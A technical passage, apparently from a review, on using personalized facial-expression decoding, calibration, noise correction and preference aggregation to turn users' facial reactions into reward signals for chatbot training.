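Zeeshan, Pedersoli and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition*, adapt a network to each new person in four steps:

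1. The software compares the new person's features with those of every training person and ranks the training people by similarity.
2. The network trains on labelled pictures of the most similar person. It also guesses labels for the new person's pictures and trains on the guesses in which it is most confident.
3. Training penalises any difference between the overall distributions of the two people's features. This is the *alignment*, which pushes the network to represent both faces in the same way.
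4. The software adds the next most similar person and repeats the process, keeping a store of relevant earlier pictures so that the network doesn't forget them.

The method raised accuracy on BioVid from 59% without adaptation to 88%. An earlier method that aligned the new person with all 77 training people reached 71%, and a version that used only those most similar to the new person reached 83%. Training on people who are very different from the new person can evidently lower accuracy. On a second dataset, of people with shoulder pain, the new method raised accuracy from 78% to 88%. A network trained on the new person's own labelled pictures reached 96%.

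The guessing in step 2 is the weak point. If a network has learned that smiles mean approval, it will confidently label a user's smiles as approval, even if that user smiles at bad answers. Training on those guesses makes the error worse. The recordings must also include the reactions the system needs to recognise, and someone who reads with a still face may not provide any for weeks.

### Adapting with neutral footage

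Two methods from 2025 need only a short video of the person's neutral face. Such video is easy to collect, but ordinary adaptation works badly with it, because a network adapted only on neutral pictures of a person tends to learn that the person is always neutral. Sharafi, Ollivier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Source-Free Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition with Neutral Target Data*, applied two existing adaptation methods to neutral footage from BioVid. Accuracy fell from 69% without adaptation to 50% with one method and 60% with the other.

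Sharafi and colleagues generate the expressions missing from a new person's pictures. One part of their network extracts what identifies a person, and another extracts the expression. A third part combines the new person's identity with a training person's pained expression to make an artificial picture of the new person in pain. Two further networks check that the picture shows the right person and the right expression. The method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 95% for a network trained on real labelled pictures of the new person. It had most trouble with subtle or ambiguous expressions, particularly in older people.

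The other method skips the artificial pictures and changes the features directly. Sharafi, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition*, proceed as follows:

1. They train a classifier on the training people's expressions and then freeze it.
2. They train a second network, the translator, on pairs of training people. It takes the features of one person's face and changes their average and spread to match the other person's. It also has to keep the expression the same, as judged by the frozen classifier.
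3. For a new person, they adjust a few layers of the translator using neutral frames. The classifier's output has to stay the same before and after translation.
4. When the system is in use, the translator converts each new picture of that person into features like those of the training people, and the frozen classifier reads the result.

The adjustment takes about a second per batch of 64 pictures. On BioVid, it raised the F1 score from .65 to .78, compared with .90 for training on the person's own labels. The results for an older participant were much weaker, at .58.

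Some of the paper's other results for individual people need checking. On one collection of everyday videos, all ten people's scores rose by exactly .3396, which would almost never happen if each person were measured separately. The BioVid gains vary from person to person, as expected.

Neither method can learn how the new person reacts, because neutral footage contains no reactions. Both assume that pain changes the person's neutral face in roughly the way it changes other people's. Someone like Dev would look the same as anyone else in the neutral video.

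### Adapting during use

A system can also adapt to a person during use, without a separate recording session. *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026) describes a method that does this by matching each new person to similar people in the training data. The method improved recognition of pain and stress overall, though results still varied between people.

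*Test-Time Adaptation with Online Personalized Energy-Based Cache for Fine-Grained Video Expression Recognition* (Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores no examples from the people it was trained on. Instead, it keeps two collections of features from the user's videos. One holds clips that the system classified with confidence, and the other holds less certain clips, which count as evidence against the least likely class. For each expression the user hasn't yet shown, the system creates an example by adjusting the current clip's features until the classifier recognises that expression. It classifies each new clip partly by its similarity to these examples.

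With adaptation, the model's average F1 score on BioVid was .78, compared with .67 for the same kind of model without adaptation and .73 for the best rival method. But scores varied widely from person to person. For one person, the adapted model scored .83 and the best rival scored .62. For another, it scored .33, which is lower than any of the six rival methods and the same as a program would score on a balanced test by giving the same answer for every clip.

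The method raised the F1 score for recognizing stress from .45 to .67, but the score for ambivalence rose only from .40 to .41. Even .41 may overstate what the system could detect, because its accuracy on that test was 69%, and a program that reached 69% by always giving the more common answer would also have an F1 score of about .41.

### The ambivalence dataset

Ambivalence is closer than pain to what a reward model needs, because it involves evaluating something and is often subtle. González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, collected 1,427 videos from 300 people across Canada. Participants used their own cameras to record answers to up to seven questions, including one about something they enjoyed but wished they would stop doing.

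Three trained annotators used the face, body, voice and words to mark when each speaker seemed ambivalent or hesitant. In unclear cases, they could watch the speaker's other videos to learn how that person usually behaved, so human judges also benefit from a personal baseline. On a small sample that all three annotated, their agreement was .65 for whole videos and .41 for individual frames, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The speakers could rate their own emotional responses, but the researchers did not use these ratings as labels. Scores on this dataset therefore measure agreement with the annotators, even when the software trains on "the person's own labels".

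*Multimodal Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Personalized Digital Health Interventions* (González-González, Belharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting a model to each person in the test set. The model used only the video, without sound or words. The table gives its F1 score averaged over the two classes, ambivalent and not ambivalent.

| Method | Data used for adaptation | Average F1 |
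|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | .489 |
| Best method without the training people's videos | The person's unlabelled video | .517 |
| Best method with the training people's videos | The person's unlabelled video and other people's labelled video | .542 |
| Fine-tuning | The person's labelled video | .586 |

The best unlabelled method closed a little over half of the gap between no adaptation and fine-tuning. But all the scores were low. In the original benchmark, labelling every frame "not ambivalent" scored .446, so even a model with access to the person's labels did only moderately better than one that never detected ambivalence. Scores also varied a lot between people, with standard deviations of .07 to .10, about as large as the benefit of fine-tuning. In the 2025 dataset paper, some unlabelled methods did worse than no adaptation for people aged 45 to 54.

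The feature-translation study reports very different scores on the same dataset: .15 without adaptation, .57 with neutral footage and .95 with the person's labels. It tested only ten people and used a different network, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. How each study divided a person's frames between training and testing could also matter, because neighbouring video frames look almost identical and a model trained on one can easily label the next. The larger test suggests that labels help modestly, so a developer who saw only the .95 could overestimate their benefit.

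### Fine-tuning on labelled reactions

If a user's reactions are labelled, a decoder can learn that this particular user smiles at bad answers. *A Comparison of General vs Personalised Affective Models* (Arapakis, Athanasakos and Jose, 2010) tested how much a person's own data helps software tell from their face whether a document is relevant to a search. Sixteen people searched for material on topics such as celebrity gossip and global warming while a webcam recorded them. They believed the camera was tracking their eyes. The search page hid titles and summaries, so they had to open each document to judge it. They bookmarked the relevant ones.

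The researchers began with about 19,000 frames from other people. They then added either more frames from other people or the same number from the person whose reactions they wanted to decode.

| Frames added | From other people | From the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,430 | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| 2,860 | 50.8% | 55.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The smaller amount of personal data made no significant difference, but the larger amount did. The number of frames is a misleading measure of how much data was necessary. All the frames recorded during one document share a single label, so 2,860 frames represent far fewer than 2,860 judgments. They could still have come from as many as 64 labelled documents, because the searchers opened about 96 documents each and the researchers used two thirds of each person's data for training.

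Arapakis and colleagues also trained a general model and a personal model separately and took a weighted average of their predictions. The best weights were 0.7 for the personal model and 0.3 for the general one. Personal data helped some people much more than others, and the researchers suspected that some participants were less natural and expressive in a laboratory.

Labeling took little extra work in this experiment because bookmarking was already part of the task. A chatbot developer could get labels from similar actions, such as copying an answer or asking for it to be rewritten. But users don't always like the answers they copy, and if developers can tell from such actions what users think, they may not need to analyze users' faces.

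Personal differences were probably much larger in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (Rudovic, Lee and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recorded 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13, in Japan and Serbia, during 25-minute therapy sessions with a small humanoid robot. Five experts watched the recordings and rated how pleasant each child's state seemed and how activated and engaged the child was. The software used the child's face, body and voice, along with signals from a wristband.

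The network had shared layers that learned from all the children, followed by layers for each country, each sex and finally each child. Its scores matched the experts' significantly better than those of a network without the personal layers for 24 children on pleasantness, 23 on activation and 31 on engagement. For some children, the personal layers made the match worse. They failed most clearly for two girls in Japan, for whom the network had so little data that it learned accidental details of their recordings.

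Rudovic and colleagues randomly split each child's data from a single session into training and test sets. The results therefore don't show whether a model fitted on Monday would still work on Friday, when the child might be tired or used to the robot. The labels also required five experts, which no company could afford for every user. A company would have to ask users for ratings instead, although passive cues were supposed to save them that effort. Asking for ratings is only worthwhile if a short period of rating lets the model interpret reactions over a much longer period.

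### How many labels it takes

The number of labels a developer needs depends on how much people differ and how noisy their reactions are. A simple model describes the strength of person i's reaction, y, as

y = a_i + b_i·r + noise

Here r is how much the person likes the item, measured in standard deviations from their own average. The baseline a_i is how much they smile at an average item, and the slope b_i is how much more they smile when r rises by one. Most people's slopes are probably positive. A slope of zero means their smile is unrelated to how much they like the item, and a negative slope means they smile more at items they like less.

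The formula shows why unlabelled footage can't reveal a reversed meaning. With enough footage, the average of y gives the baseline. The variance of y is b_i² plus the variance of the noise, so it doesn't depend on the sign of the slope. A person with a slope of 0.5 and another with a slope of −0.5 have the same average and the same variance. If they like and dislike items equally often and equally strongly, their smile scores can't be told apart without knowing which items they liked.

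A developer could use the same slope for everyone, which would fail for unusual people, or estimate each slope only from that person's labels, which would be unreliable when labels are few. *Partial pooling* combines the two:

estimated slope = w × (slope from the person's labels) + (1 − w) × (average slope in the group)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

In this formula, n is the number of labels, τ is the standard deviation of slopes across people, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula applies when the baseline is already known from unlabelled footage. As labels accumulate, w rises from near 0 towards 1, and the estimate moves from the group average towards the value given by the person's own data.

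Suppose the average slope is 0.5, slopes vary across people with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Hana smiles at bad answers, so her true slope is −0.5. The table shows what a developer would conclude if her labels happened to give exactly that slope each time.

| Number of labels | Weight on Hana's own data | Estimated slope | Probability that her slope is negative |
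|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 4 | .50 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 12 | .75 | −0.25 | 84% |
| 36 | .90 | −0.40 | 99% |

After four labels, the developer can't tell whether Hana smiles at good answers or bad ones. At that point it's best to ignore her smile, which is still better than taking it to mean the opposite of what it does.

These figures are optimistic because they are based on a correlation of about .45 between smiling and liking for a typical person. In North and colleagues' study, observers' guesses of picture ratings correlated only .14 with the actual ratings. If smiles are that weakly related to liking, and slopes vary in proportion, Hana would need about 50 labels before her own data counted as much as the group average, and about 150 before the developer could be 84% sure that her smile is reversed.

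A model that is given a user's identity still has to learn that person's baseline and slope from labeled examples, which may be one reason identity labels didn't help the model that used mouse movements and gaze. In the autism study, by contrast, the two girls' personal layers seem to have overfit a small amount of data.

Partial pooling works best when the group resembles the person. A developer could pool a user with people whose reactions have been similar so far, much as Zeeshan and colleagues start with the most similar people in the training data. But people whose reactions look alike may still have different slopes, and only labels can show whether they smile for the same reasons.

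### A calibration session

A developer could get labels without asking for ratings by showing items whose value to the person is already known. Cui and colleagues did this in their taxi experiment by paying observers according to the taxi's earnings. A chatbot could use questions from the user's field, where the user will recognise a wrong answer, or instructions the user has already given. For example, someone who has asked for short answers in Spanish probably won't be pleased by a long one in English.

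A session for one user might go like this:

1. The user reads a plain text for 30 seconds while the camera records a baseline.
2. The chatbot shows 40 short answers in random order, half of which the user should like and half of which the user should dislike. At 20 seconds each, this takes a little over 13 minutes.
3. Both halves include easy and difficult material, so that the decoder can't mistake a frown of concentration for disapproval.
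4. The developer fits the baseline and slope on 30 of the answers, using partial pooling, and tests the decoder on the other ten.
5. The developer repeats the test with the recordings matched to the wrong answers, to check that the decoder is using the user's face.

Ten test answers are too few to judge one user's decoder precisely. Random guessing would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. The test would reveal a decoder that fails completely, but the developer would need results from many users to measure a small improvement.

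The items should resemble what the chatbot will normally produce. Jokes would provoke clearer reactions, but they would calibrate the decoder for amusement rather than approval. The known values can also be wrong, because a user may find a mistake in their own field funny, or be too bored by a familiar question to enjoy a correct answer.

People may also react more strongly during calibration than they do later. In the museum game, trainers were easier to read when they knew their faces counted. If users recognise that a session is testing their faces, it could produce slopes that are too steep, and the decoder would then underestimate how much they like things in everyday use.

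A decoder calibrated while a person is alone may fail when others are present. Other people can change the baseline, as they did for the preschool children watching cartoons, and the slope, as the experimenter did for people in pain. A developer would need separate baseline and slope values for each setting, and a way to tell which setting the user is in.

Calibrations also go out of date, because people's expressivity can shift over several months. Some changes are easy to correct. A new beard or a brighter lamp mainly alters the baseline, which the system can measure again from unlabelled footage. A change in the slope is harder to notice. If a user first smiles at a chatbot's apologies with pleasure and later smiles at them in exasperation, the camera may record the same smile both times.

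The system could therefore ask for an occasional rating after the first session. A rating would be most useful when the user's face suggests one opinion and the answer itself suggests another. Such answers would be an unusual sample, however, so the developer should also request some ratings at random to measure how accurate the decoder still is.

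## How much a reward model can learn from weak and sparse reactions

Even a decoder calibrated to one person will often guess wrong. If the wrong guesses are random, a developer can compensate by collecting more reactions. The number needed depends on how accurate each guess is, how often people react visibly, and whether the errors are independent. Collecting more reactions does not remove errors that always point the same way, but the calculations below assume random error only.

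### From correlation to accuracy

Research on faces and feelings usually reports correlations, but a reward model needs to know which of two answers someone liked better. Suppose liking and smiling follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with a correlation of r. The chance that the person liked the answer with the stronger smile better is then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

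with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. The average of .30 from the 2021 meta-analysis of emotions and expressions gives about 60%. For the .14 that North and colleagues found with pictures, the formula gives 54.5%. They reported 57%, which is the result of a simpler rule that adds half the correlation to 50%.

The formula slightly overestimates how much can be learned from real faces, because it assumes that every answer produces a measurable amount of smiling. Many answers produce none, and two blank faces don't show which answer was better.

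### Information in one reaction

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability p of being yes, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H of a yes-or-no question is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If a user is as likely to like a response as to dislike it, a reaction that is right with probability p reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to H(p), so it supplies 1 − H(p) bits. The last column of the table gives the number of independent reactions a developer needs for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

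| Accuracy of one reaction | Matching correlation | Information (bits) | Reactions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | .14 | 0.006 | about 335 |
| 60% | .31 | 0.03 | about 65 |
| 75% | .71 | 0.19 | about 9 |
| 90% | .95 | 0.53 | 3 |

The information in each vote falls much faster than its accuracy. When accuracy is near 50%, halving its margin over chance cuts the information to a quarter, so it takes four times as many votes to learn the same amount.

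Weak reactions can provide nearly as much information in total as ratings, because users rate so few turns. The programmers in Nam and colleagues' logs rated about 0.6% of turns. If those ratings are 90% accurate, the six ratings in a thousand turns supply about 3.2 bits of information. If one turn in ten produces a visible reaction with an accuracy of 60%, the hundred reactions in a thousand turns supply about 2.9 bits, with no effort from the user.

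### How many events a vote needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a user prefers short answers to long ones, and counts each reaction as a vote. If each reaction has a 60% chance of being read correctly, the developer needs about 65 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If only one answer in ten produces a visible reaction, the user has to read about 650 answers, which would take about a month at 20 a day.

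That estimate assumes that every reaction is about length. Someone who generally prefers short answers will sometimes like a long one better. If the general preference holds in 80% of cases, a reaction that is 60% accurate matches it only 56% of the time (.8 × .6 + .2 × .4). The vote then needs about 185 reactions, or 1,850 answers, which takes three months, and the user's preference may change in that time.

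Rare reactions aren't necessarily weak, however. The invented woman who rarely smiled did so after only 11% of answers, but 91% of her smiles followed an answer she liked. If she liked short answers and disliked long ones, and saw equal numbers of each, at least two of every three smiles would follow short answers about 98% of the time. She would smile three times in about 27 answers.

A developer can't get 65 votes by showing one person the same answer 65 times. If she smiled the first time because of a joke next to a wrong explanation, the joke will still be there the second time. She will also remember her first reaction, and may be bored or irritated by the repetition. When the errors in n reactions have a correlation of ρ with one another, the reactions are worth only

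n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is .2, 65 reactions are worth fewer than five, and even a million would be worth no more than five. Reactions to different answers in one sitting can have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the person's mood and the lighting affect all of them.

### What silence can mean

Most answers produce no visible reaction. A user who shows none may be indifferent, satisfied with an answer that worked as expected, keeping a strong opinion to herself, or looking at her phone. The first three can look identical, but a camera can often detect that she is looking away, in which case the developer should discard the event.

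A still face reveals more when the person smiles often. For the woman who rarely smiles, the absence of a smile supplies only about a tenth of the information in her reactions. The polite man from the same example smiles at most of the answers, good or bad, so about four fifths of the information in his reactions comes from the times he doesn't smile.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found that people who deliberately train a machine also differ in what they mean by giving no feedback. Participants taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Participants could press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing.

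| Strategy | Usual response to a correct move | Usual response to a wrong move | Training sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Nothing | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Nothing | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Nothing | Nothing | 3 |

These sessions came from 105 people, some of them recruited from dog-training forums. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues report that experience with dogs made trainers more likely to rely on rewards alone, a common way to train real dogs. When the researchers recruited paid online workers instead, about 86% of the sessions they analysed were balanced. Trainers changed strategy partway through about 15% of sessions in the first experiment.

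The researchers' model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, withholds a reward from a move that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and withholds punishment from a move that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct move
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong move

Suppose a reward-focused trainer misjudges 5% of moves (ε = .05), withholds reward 10% of the time (μ⁺ = .1) and withholds punishment 90% of the time (μ⁻ = .9). The probability of silence is then .14 after a correct move and .86 after a wrong one. Because silence is about six times as likely after a wrong move, the learner should treat it as criticism. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two withholding rates swapped, silence is more likely after a correct move and should be treated as praise. If a trainer withholds reward and punishment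 equally often, silence carries no information about whether the move was correct.

Once explicit feedback has established the correct response to some of the rats, a learner can work out whether its trainer tends to stay silent after correct moves or wrong ones. A version of the program that did this learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that assumed a balanced trainer.

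A program that assumes the wrong training strategy can learn much more slowly or fail. In a simulated navigation task with a reward-focused trainer, a program that inferred the trainer's strategy needed about 69 steps to identify the goal, while one that assumed a balanced trainer needed 153. A program that assumed a punishment-focused trainer failed in most runs because it treated each silence after a mistake as approval.

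The same calculation could apply to passive viewers, with smiles and frowns in place of key presses. Learning would take much longer, though, because facial expressions are far less accurate than the trainers' key presses, which were wrong only about 3–9% of the time.

The meaning of silence may also change as a system improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a training strategy called diminishing returns, in which people gradually stop praising a good action as the learner adopts it. A user who smiled at an assistant's first good translation may not smile at the fiftieth. One older method that Loftin and colleagues used for comparison counts silence as a reward of zero, so its estimate of a good action's value falls towards zero even though the trainer is satisfied.

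### Correcting for known error rates

Machine-learning researchers treat wrong guesses about liking as *noisy labels*. If a developer knows how often each kind of error occurs, a correction can make the rewards right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the errors with a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true reward and a column for each observed one. Multiplying the inverse of this matrix by the list of true reward values gives the number to substitute for each observation. With only two outcomes, worth 1 for a liked answer and 0 for a disliked one, the calculation reduces to

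corrected reward = (x − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here x is 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile, f is how often the person smiles at a disliked answer, and m is how often they don't smile at a liked one. The table applies this to the two invented readers and to a third who smiles at 60% of liked answers and 40% of disliked ones.

| Reader | f | m | Reward for a smile | Reward for no smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
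| Woman who rarely smiles | .02 | .80 | 5.44 | −0.11 |
| Polite man | .70 | .10 | 1.50 | −3.50 |
| Reader with 60% accuracy | .40 | .40 | 3.00 | −2.00 |

For all three, liked answers now average exactly 1 and disliked answers 0. The correction also accounts for silence, which counts heavily against an answer when it comes from the polite man but hardly at all when it comes from the woman. Without the correction, answers the man disliked would average .70 and answers the woman liked would average .20, so a reward model trained on both readers would learn to score the answers he dislikes above the ones she likes.

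If everyone had the same error rates, correcting for them would shift and scale all the scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The correction matters most when error rates differ between people or settings, or when training weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The correction adds no information. It makes the reward right on average but also makes it vary widely, and only more data can smooth out that variation. Wang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the data a learner needs, and with two outcomes this limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − f − m)². The limit is 25 times as high as with perfect rewards for the reader with 60% accuracy, and 4 times as high at 75% accuracy. When f and m add up to 1, the person smiles equally often at good and bad answers, and the formula divides by zero.

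*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) tested a correction of this kind on small language models learning to solve school mathematics problems. In training, a model wrote several solutions to each problem and learned to favour those with above-average rewards. The researchers flipped some of the rewards at random. The table shows how many problems one model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved after this training.

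| Wrong solutions rewarded | Correct solutions not rewarded | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 74.3% | |
| 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 30% | 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% |

Correction recovered about half of the loss at the middle noise level and less than a third at the highest. The researchers had set the error rates in these tests themselves, so they knew them. For existing reward models with unknown error rates, they first estimated the rates from about 750 correct and 750 wrong solutions. Correction still helped, by up to 6.7 percentage points.

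Error rates are harder to estimate for faces. El Mansouri and colleagues give a formula for how many examples are enough to estimate the denominator, 1 − f − m, to a chosen precision. If reactions are 60% accurate, about 3,500 liked and 3,500 disliked answers are enough to come within 25% of the true value with 95% confidence. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough, but no single user will label thousands of answers. A developer would have to combine data from many users, although their error rates may differ.

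### Preference noise in language models

A reaction that indicates the better of two answers 60% of the time is equivalent to a preference label with 40% noise. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how noise at that level affects training. They used a large reward model in place of a human judge, flipped a share of its choices, and trained a smaller model on the altered choices to summarise posts or continue conversations. They counted how often the reward model preferred the trained model's output to the original model's.

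Below 30% noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse. Weak reactions are therefore usable, but they fall in the range where noise has a large effect, so a slightly more accurate decoder could improve the model a lot. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% may help far more than raising it from 80% to 85%.

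Deliberate choices are noisy too. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences disagree with those of experts. Mouse movements and gaze predicted preferences with 64% accuracy, which was accurate enough to be useful for training. When Chang and colleagues used these predictions to train eight language models, answer quality rose by an average of 0.35, compared with 0.12 when they used a reward model that saw only the text.

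Noisy labels can damage a reward model in ways that the usual test, how accurately it ranks new pairs of answers, doesn't detect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in a set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers and trained two sizes of reward model on them. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

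Wu then had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the smaller reward models to pick the best. A model trained on the original labels judged the picks. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as noise increased and disappeared at 50%. Yet even the reward model trained on pure noise gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the system was improving. A developer who trains on facial reactions should therefore keep a separate set of careful ratings for testing.

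It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in quality, the reward models learned almost nothing, but flipping the 30% with the largest difference did little harm. Facial reactions are also least accurate when someone likes two answers about equally. However, Wu reversed every close pair, so the models were trained on the wrong preference each time, whereas a weak reaction to a close pair is closer to random. Gao and colleagues tested noise of that kind and found it about as harmful as errors spread evenly over all pairs.

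Some training methods tolerate noisy labels better than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that noise quickly reduces accuracy with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Methods designed for noisy labels tolerated noise better, and the best one estimates a separate probability of error for each pair. If the labels came from facial expressions, such a method could give less weight to a pair when the user's expression barely changed or the tracker lost part of the face.

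### Many viewers of one item

Sixty-five reactions are a lot to collect from one person, but a popular video can get that many in a minute. The errors in different viewers' reactions are also much closer to independent than the errors in one viewer's repeated reactions.

Oakes, Peschel and Barraclough (2024), in *Inter-subject correlation of audience facial expressions predicts audience engagement during theatrical performances*, filmed theatre audiences in Britain and Australia and analysed 193 faces. For each minute, they calculated how closely every pair's expressions rose and fell together. Happy expressions were the most synchronised, but in the three performances the researchers examined most closely, the correlation between two people averaged only .07 and peaked at .42.

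A correlation of .07 means that one person's smile says almost nothing about the next person's, but averaging helps here as it did with advertisements. If any two faces correlate at ρ, the averages of two separate audiences of n people correlate at

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = .07, this gives .43 for audiences of 10 and .79 for audiences of 50. Someone who knew when one audience of 50 smiled could therefore predict fairly well when another would.

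Oakes and colleagues compared the synchrony of 44 to 50 faces with ratings by the production's dramaturge, an expert on the play who advised the director. She had predicted, on a scale from 1 to 3, how strongly each scene would hold the audience's attention. Synchrony accounted for 24%, 19% and 22% of the variation in her ratings in the three performances, respectively.

These percentages are probably too high. The researchers measured synchrony over one-minute windows that moved forward two seconds at a time, so neighbouring measurements were nearly identical. An hour-long performance contains only 60 non-overlapping minutes, and six unrelated measurements would account for about 10% of the variation among them by chance. The audience also never reported how engaged they were. People sitting close together were slightly more synchronised, perhaps because they caught each other's smiles or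 had come with friends, so their reactions weren't fully independent.

Synchrony has a practical advantage over the amount of smiling, because a correlation is unaffected by differences in people's resting faces. But it measures shared attention better than approval, since an audience can also grimace together. A developer could use synchrony to find which parts of a tutorial hold people's attention, and use average smiling or ratings to find out whether people liked those parts.

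### Adding a few explicit ratings

For a single user, weak reactions may be most useful as a supplement to a few ratings. Candon (2025) investigates this approach for robots in *Towards Better Robot Learners*.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) provides a way to put different kinds of feedback on a common scale. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice that becomes more likely the more reward it stands for. If someone chooses between A and B, the probability of choosing A is

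exp(β·r_A) / (exp(β·r_A) + exp(β·r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and β measures how closely the choice follows them. If the rewards differ by 1, a β of 1.39 gives 80% accuracy, which might suit a rating, and a β of 0.41 gives 60%, which might suit a facial reaction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same approach to describe six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations.

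Once each kind of feedback has a likelihood, the developer multiplies them:

P(reward | ratings, reactions) ∝ P(reward) × P(ratings | reward) × P(reactions | reward)

This calculation is valid if the errors in the ratings and reactions are independent once the reward is fixed. Cui and colleagues used the reaction part of it in their taxi experiment. They started with equal probabilities for every possible ranking of the three objects and updated them after each reaction.

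Suppose a developer wants to know whether a user, Ivan, prefers short answers, and starts with even odds. Each rating is right 80% of the time, so a rating in favour of short answers multiplies the odds by .8/.2, or 4, and a rating against short answers divides them by 4. Each reaction is right 60% of the time, so it multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. Ivan gives three ratings, two of them for short answers, and 30 visible reactions, 18 of them for short answers.

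| Evidence | Odds that Ivan prefers short answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Reactions only | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| Both | 45.6 to 1 | 98% |

One rating carries about as much information as ten of these reactions, but Ivan has given ten times as many reactions as ratings, so both contribute.

The result depends on giving reactions the right weight. Suppose all three ratings had favoured long answers, making the odds 64 to 1 against short ones. If the developer correctly assumed that reactions were 60% accurate, the same 30 reactions would leave a 15% chance that Ivan prefers short answers. If the developer wrongly assumed 75%, each reaction would multiply or divide the odds by 3, and the chance would come out at 92%, so a few extra smiles would outweigh three deliberate ratings. The developer can estimate the accuracy of reactions from answers that users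 both rated and reacted to, and count repeated reactions to the same answer as little more than one.

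## Errors that more reactions do not remove

Random errors partly cancel out as a developer collects more reactions, but a *systematic error* always points the same way, so it stays the same size. If a decoder's estimates have a random error of typical size σ and are also always too high by an amount b, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.2 and σ = 1, this comes to 0.08 for 25 reactions and 0.0404 for 2,500. A hundred times as much data only halves the error, and almost all of the remaining error is b². The developer has to measure something else to find b, and what to measure depends on what causes it.

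### Expressive people outvote reserved ones

Suppose ten people read answers A and B. One, who has an expressive face, prefers A, and the decoder scores her reaction to A 3 points higher than her reaction to B. The other nine prefer B, but they are reserved, so the decoder scores each one's reaction to B only 0.2 points higher. Added together, the scores favour A by 3 − 9 × 0.2, or 1.2 points, although nine of the ten readers preferred B. The total would still favour A with a million readers in the same proportions.

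The developer could divide each person's scores by the gap that person usually shows between two answers. If the lively woman's usual gap is 3 and everyone else's is 0.2, each reader counts equally and B wins by nine to one. But this also erases real differences in how much people care. If the answers are about insulin, and the woman has diabetes while the others are just curious, her preference should probably count for more.

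A few people can dominate the average in real recordings too. *Escalating frustration*, a replication of an earlier experiment, compared people's muscle activity after they won and after the experiment blocked them from winning. The smiling muscle was slightly more active on average after wins, but the difference was not significant and came from a small proportion of the participants.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem *hidden context*, which is any information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as a reader's expressivity. They show that the outcome depends on how the developer trains the model. A model fitted to numerical scores by least squares learns the average score, so people with large scores have the most influence. A model trained on comparisons ranks answers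 by their *Borda count*, the average probability that someone prefers the answer to an alternative. Each comparison counts the same however strongly the person feels. With the ten readers above, training on scores would favour A, while training on comparisons would favour B.

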